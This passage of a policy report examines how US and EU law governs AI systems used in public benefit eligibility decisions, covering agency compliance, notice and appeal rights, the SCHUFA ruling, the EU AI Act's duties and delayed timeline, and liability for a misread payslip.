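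*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. It calls on agencies to collect lessons from past purchases and apply them to new ones.

### Which agencies had complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The public can follow their progress mainly through AI inventories, the lists of AI uses that a 2022 law requires most agencies to publish each year. Langevin (2025), in *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*, puts the total at more than 1,700 uses by the end of 2024.

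One of these is a Department of Veterans Affairs model that screens changes to beneficiaries' bank details for fraud. A veteran whose payment stops after a change of bank can learn from the inventory that the model exists and ask whether it flagged the change. The inventory cannot show whether the model was wrong in that veteran's case.

The broadest public account of compliance dates from just after the deadline. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the inventories:

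| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation and took four others out of operation |
| Labor | Reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Gave no information on an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
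| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
| Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce | Had not posted an updated inventory or replied |

Health and Human Services is a serious omission because it oversees Medicare and Medicaid. FedScoop gave no results for USDA or the Social Security Administration, which are also important for benefits. Even a complete entry shows only that an agency says it has tested a system, not that the test was good enough to find errors.

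Reclassification can be legitimate. The two Energy Department uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that need not be the basis of any important decision. In a benefit office, if workers accept nearly every AI suggestion without checking it, the output is in practice the main basis for their decisions. But a manager could still argue that it is not a "principal basis" because the worker decides and the AI only advises.

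The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had "not consistently" followed the reporting rules, according to FedScoop. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, more than three years after Congress began requiring publication. GAO also found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

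### What a notice must tell the applicant

An appeal can expose an error that every earlier check missed, but only if the applicant knows what to dispute. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court held that before a state ends welfare payments, it must give recipients timely notice with the reasons and a hearing where they can present evidence and question witnesses against them. An impartial official must then decide based on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons.

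The Court took a more flexible approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed three things: how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce an error and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Evidence that a model often misreads payslips would strengthen the argument for another safeguard, but a claimant would struggle to make that argument if the agency had never measured the errors.

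SNAP households that appeal a cut or termination in time can generally keep their benefits until the decision, but may have to repay them if they lose. The mother in the first example would not have this protection because she was a new applicant and had no benefits to continue.

Due process requires the notice to give the agency's reason for the decision, even when that reason comes from a model. "Our system found an income discrepancy" would not tell the mother what she needs to disprove. She would see the mistake at once if the notice said that the agency had counted $3,900 a month because it treated a $900 payslip as one week's pay, and that this total exceeded the limit for three people. SNAP rules do not clearly require that much detail, but the federal ruling in Arkansas shows that a court can reject an explanation that does not let people understand a cut.

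The agency also has to make sure the notice gives the real reason. It could use software that fills in the figure, the source document and the rule from the record of what the agent did, rather than having a language model explain the result afterwards.

SNAP's general rules do not require the notice to mention AI, and M-25-21 does not require federal agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision. Langevin notes that the previous federal guidance required agencies to report whether they notified people affected by certain AI systems. The mother can dispute the income figure without knowing that a model calculated it but, as in Michigan, she would not know to ask for evidence about the tool.

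A clear notice lets the person who knows her own income best see the mistake. The eligibility worker learns of it only if that person responds, and managers learn of a pattern of mistakes only if someone traces successful appeals back to the tool.

### A tool that checks the stated reason against the law

An agency could check a notice before sending it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built an experimental tool that tests whether the explanation for a CalFresh decision could justify it under California's rules. It works in three steps:

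1. OpenAI's o1 model translates each provision of the state's CalFresh rulebook into a logical rule and keeps the citation. One rule is that a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size.
2. The model translates the agency's explanation into the same terms, and the software adds facts about the case, such as income and household size.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the rules, facts, explanation and decision. If they conflict, it lists the provisions involved.

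The researchers took their cases from published appeal decisions. In one, San Diego County had ended the benefits of a man who lived alone. Every two weeks, he earned $336 at a Target store and received $900 in unemployment pay. The county multiplied both by 2.167 to get a monthly income of $2,678.41, above the $2,082 limit used in the test. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the explanation, it reported a conflict and identified the income rule.

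The man had testified that someone told him his unemployment pay would not count as income. If so, he had relied on wrong advice, but officials could not learn that, or who gave the advice, by checking the notice.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, once with the real decision and once with the opposite one. They report overall accuracy of 97.7%, with all the errors in the student-status cases. The tool was less reliable at naming the relevant provisions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and irrelevant provisions, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

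The test was easy. Most caseworkers would spot the contradiction in a notice that approves someone because their income is too high. Each test case also depended on a single provision, although real decisions often involve several. The results therefore do not establish the broader claim that the tool finds legal faults in explanations that look reasonable to people. If o1 mistranslates a provision, the tool could also repeat that mistake in every case to which the provision applies.

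The researchers say the tool evaluates the explanation, not whether the decision was correct. If the agency ran it on the mother's denial using the income in its own file, the solver would find no conflict, because $3,900 is above the limit. A supervisor might then trust the denial more. Once someone had read the payslip, her lawyer could enter the correct income of $1,950, and the solver should then find that it contradicts the agency's claim that she earned too much.

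## European law on officials who rely on a machine's score

Under European data protection law, a decision can count as automated even when an official approved it, if the machine's score determined the result in practice. In the US, by contrast, an eligibility worker who signs a SNAP denial satisfies the merit-personnel rule even if the worker simply accepted the figure on the screen.

### How a credit score became a decision

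SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it had only supplied a score and had not made a decision.

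In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If the judges had held that only the bank made a decision, the bank would have had to answer for a score it could not explain, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's worry about "a lacuna in legal protection".

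According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the Court also treated the rule as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. The rule has exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts, and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. A benefit agency would usually need such a law.

### An official who nearly always agrees

Suppose a cleaner in an EU country applies for income support of €300 a month. She earns €700 every two weeks, or about €1,517 a month. An AI system treats her payslip as one week's pay, records her income as €3,033 a month and recommends refusal. The official sees the figure and the recommendation but not the payslip, gets no warning, and signs the refusal.

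Whether this is an automated decision depends partly on what officials usually do with such recommendations. The Court looked at what happened after a poor score, so an office's overall rate of agreement can mislead. Here are two imaginary offices:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to grant that officials followed | 790 of 800 | 620 of 800 |
| Recommendations to refuse that officials followed | 120 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
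| Overall agreement | 91% | 82% |

Office B agrees with the system less often overall, but it follows 98% of recommendations to refuse, compared with 60% in Office A. The cleaner would have a much stronger argument in Office B.

Even a 98% agreement rate would not prove her case, because the Court set no threshold and officials who check every payslip will also agree with an accurate system nearly all the time. She would want to know how long the officials spent on each file and whether they opened the documents. The ruling also concerned two separate companies. If the agency runs the system itself, the main issue is whether the official genuinely reviewed the case. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

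The test can also miss poor review. The caseworkers in Los Angeles accepted about 70% of a chatbot's suggestions regardless of the chatbot's quality, which is probably too few to count as "almost all cases". The law would then treat such officials' decisions as human, although their disagreement with the chatbot did little to remove errors. The Dutch risk model might also have fallen outside the rule, because officials reduced or stopped benefits in only 60% to 70% of the cases it selected.

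### Which benefit tools the AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act closes much of that gap because it does not depend on how often officials agree with the machine's score. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, according to the list reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

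The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples, which also appear in draft guidelines from May 2026:

| What the system does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications that may contain errors or fraud | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
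| Tells a case handler a fact, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports for a case handler | Exempt |
| Translates an application | Exempt |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's classification. A model like the Dutch one would therefore be high-risk even though an official reviewed each selected file. The guidelines also treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor could not avoid the high-risk classification by selling the part that reads payslips separately from the part that recommends refusals.

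The exemptions optimistically assume that officials will check the documents behind a tool's output. The Commission exempts medical summaries because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the handler reads only the summary, a missing diagnosis can decide the case as much as a bad recommendation can. A tool that only read the cleaner's payslip might qualify for the same exemption, although her case went wrong at that step. However, systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), and a provider that relies on it must document its reasons and register the system.

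### What the provider and the agency each have to do

The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, which in a benefit office is usually the vendor. The agency is the deployer. The European Commission publishes the amended law article by article, and the main duties for a benefit system are:

| | Provider | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | State the system's accuracy, its limits, and the known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them | Check that the system is registered and assess its effects on people's rights |
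| During use | Design the system so that people can interpret, override and stop it | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |
| After a failure | Correct the system | Report serious incidents, and suspend the system if it may present a risk |

Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's weaknesses. If tests showed that the system misreads two-week payslips, the provider should state this in the instructions. Like testing under the US rules, this would warn managers about the system in general but not alert the official to the error in the cleaner's file.

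Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. The provider must also enable them to interpret the output correctly. The second requirement gives the cleaner a better argument, because an official can hardly interpret €3,033 without knowing which payslip it came from.

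Making officials aware of automation bias does little to prevent it if they have three minutes per case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an inspector can check whether an official attended a course but not whether the official remembers the lesson when busy.

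The agency's duties address officials' working conditions more directly. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". An agency would find it hard to claim that it had supported officials who had no access to payslips or no time to open them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many organisations will offer only an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state what that person may decide and what should make them step in, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

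*Article 27* also requires a public body to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The body has to describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. As with the US impact assessment, an agency that listed misread income as a risk could not later call the error unforeseeable, and if it left the risk out, a court could ask why. But the assessment can become routine paperwork. The EU's AI Office is to provide a questionnaire, and agencies may refer to parts of an earlier data protection assessment, which saves work but makes copying easier.

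### An agency that builds its own agent

An agency can become a provider without meaning to when it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or builds an agent for one, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). An agency that connects a general chatbot to its case files and asks it to assess claims therefore takes on the provider's duties as well as its own.

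That makes the agency easier to hold responsible, but the agency may not know the model's weaknesses. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a company could put that prohibition in its standard terms. The agency might still get the information through the written agreement that the Act requires between a high-risk provider and its suppliers, but it would have to ask before signing.

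### What applied in December 2026

Most of these duties were not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | In force, as interpreted in the SCHUFA ruling |
| Support for staff knowledge of AI | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
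| Telling people when they are dealing directly with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation under the AI Act | Not expressly postponed, but of doubtful use so far |
| Provider and agency duties for high-risk benefit systems, including the rights assessment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems already on the market by then | 2 August 2030 for public authorities, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

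The July amendment also removed the requirement that agencies ensure their staff have sufficient knowledge of AI. Agencies must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

The European Commission confirms that providers must already design AI systems so that people know when they are talking to one. The cleaner would learn that an agency's chatbot is a machine, but the duty to tell her that AI helped assess her claim does not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

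Even that date may not help her, because the extra time until 2030 depends on when the first unit of a model reached the EU market. An agency could install an unchanged system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, if the vendor first sold it before December 2027. A vendor that redesigned the system to read payslips better might lose the extra time, so the rule may discourage vendors from fixing known faults. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but these systems have until 2030.

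### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* gives a person the right to get from the agency a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. In the cleaner's case, the main elements should include the income of €3,033.

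The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation, and the July amendment to the Act did not change Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of older systems from most of its duties until those systems change significantly or the 2030 deadline arrives. An agency could therefore argue that it does not yet owe an explanation under the Act.

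The GDPR already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the AI Act's newer right to an explanation may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The newer right could still help the cleaner, because the GDPR right may not apply if the official's review was genuine, and the AI Act would then fill the gap.

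### Who can be made to pay

In 2022, the Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI sue whoever was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The breaches covered included a provider's failure to describe its system's limits, so the proposal fitted the cleaner's case well. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

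Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains that new rules make manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and that they now cover software, including AI systems. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date by one day, so the rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

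Losing a benefit does not by itself count as damage under the directive, which covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say that pure economic loss should not trigger liability on its own, and €300 a month in missing income support is a pure economic loss.

The answer could change if the refusal made the cleaner ill. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* notes that damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. If she developed depression, she could claim for the illness and for resulting losses, such as lost wages. She would still have to show that the defect caused the illness, though courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. She probably still could not claim the unpaid benefit, because the illness did not cause that loss.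 The directive is likely to help more when an AI system wrongly refuses medical care, because the refusal can directly cause physical harm.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves national claims based on contract or fault in place. The GDPR also allows compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of its rules. The cleaner could claim against the agency on that basis if the refusal was an unlawful automated decision. She could also argue that the false income figure breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Either GDPR claim seems more promising for her than product liability.

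### Britain's looser rule

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, then relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

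More significantly, most automated decisions no longer need to fit one of the narrow exceptions. An organisation may make them if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and these limits would affect decisions about disability benefits.

A British agency with a lawful basis for using the cleaner's income data could therefore let the system refuse her with no official involved. One advantage over the EU approach is that the agency doesn't have to present a hurried signature as a decision, and she can insist that a person look at her case. But she has to ask, and many people never challenge a refusal. An agency could also avoid the safeguards by having an official glance at each file and calling that involvement meaningful. EU agencies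 face the same temptation, because a nominal reviewer can help them avoid the prohibition.

### When the provider and the agency blame each other

Suppose the agency refuses the cleaner's claim in 2031, when all the EU duties apply. She wins an appeal after eight months and receives the €2,400 she was owed. By then she has paid €400 in late fees and interest on a loan for her rent. The provider says an official should have checked the payslip. The agency says the system gave no warning and nobody had told it about two-week pay.

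The best argument for the new laws is that each of these statements can now be tested against a document:

| What the records show | Who failed in a duty |
|---|---|
| The provider knew about the error but left it out of the instructions | The provider |
| The instructions described the error and told the agency to display payslips, but it did not | The agency |
| Nobody had tested two-week payslips | Probably the provider, because such payslips are common and the error was foreseeable |
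| The agency had seen the same error before and kept using the system without reporting it | The agency, and perhaps the provider too |

With such records, neither side can rely on a general claim that the other was responsible for checking. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* criticises some of the Act's solutions but calls it "a remarkable step forward" on automated decisions by public authorities.

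However, the cleaner may never see these records, and the provider's instructions go to the agency. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority can demand documents and fine the provider, but a fine would not repay her €400. Each country decides how far it can fine public bodies, and the Dutch case showed that such a fine may come out of public money.

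The agency may also have deleted the log. It must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If it kept them for only six months, it would have deleted the record of the misread payslip two months before she won. An agency that expects appeals should keep logs until the last appeal ends, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

The case is harder if everyone complied. The provider truthfully stated an accuracy of 96% and listed two-week payslips as a weakness. The agency trained its officials, displayed the payslips and completed the rights assessment. The official was careful but missed this error. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, so an agency with 50,000 claims a year might accept 2,000 wrong recommendations and rely on officials to catch them. Everyone would have records showing they had done their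 duty, but the cleaner would still be €400 short unless national law or the GDPR made the agency pay.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. If the refusal letter had included an explanation, the cleaner could have sent back the payslip within days, before she missed the first rent payment. The AI Act only gives her a right to obtain that explanation, so unless national law requires it in the letter, she has to know about the right and ask.
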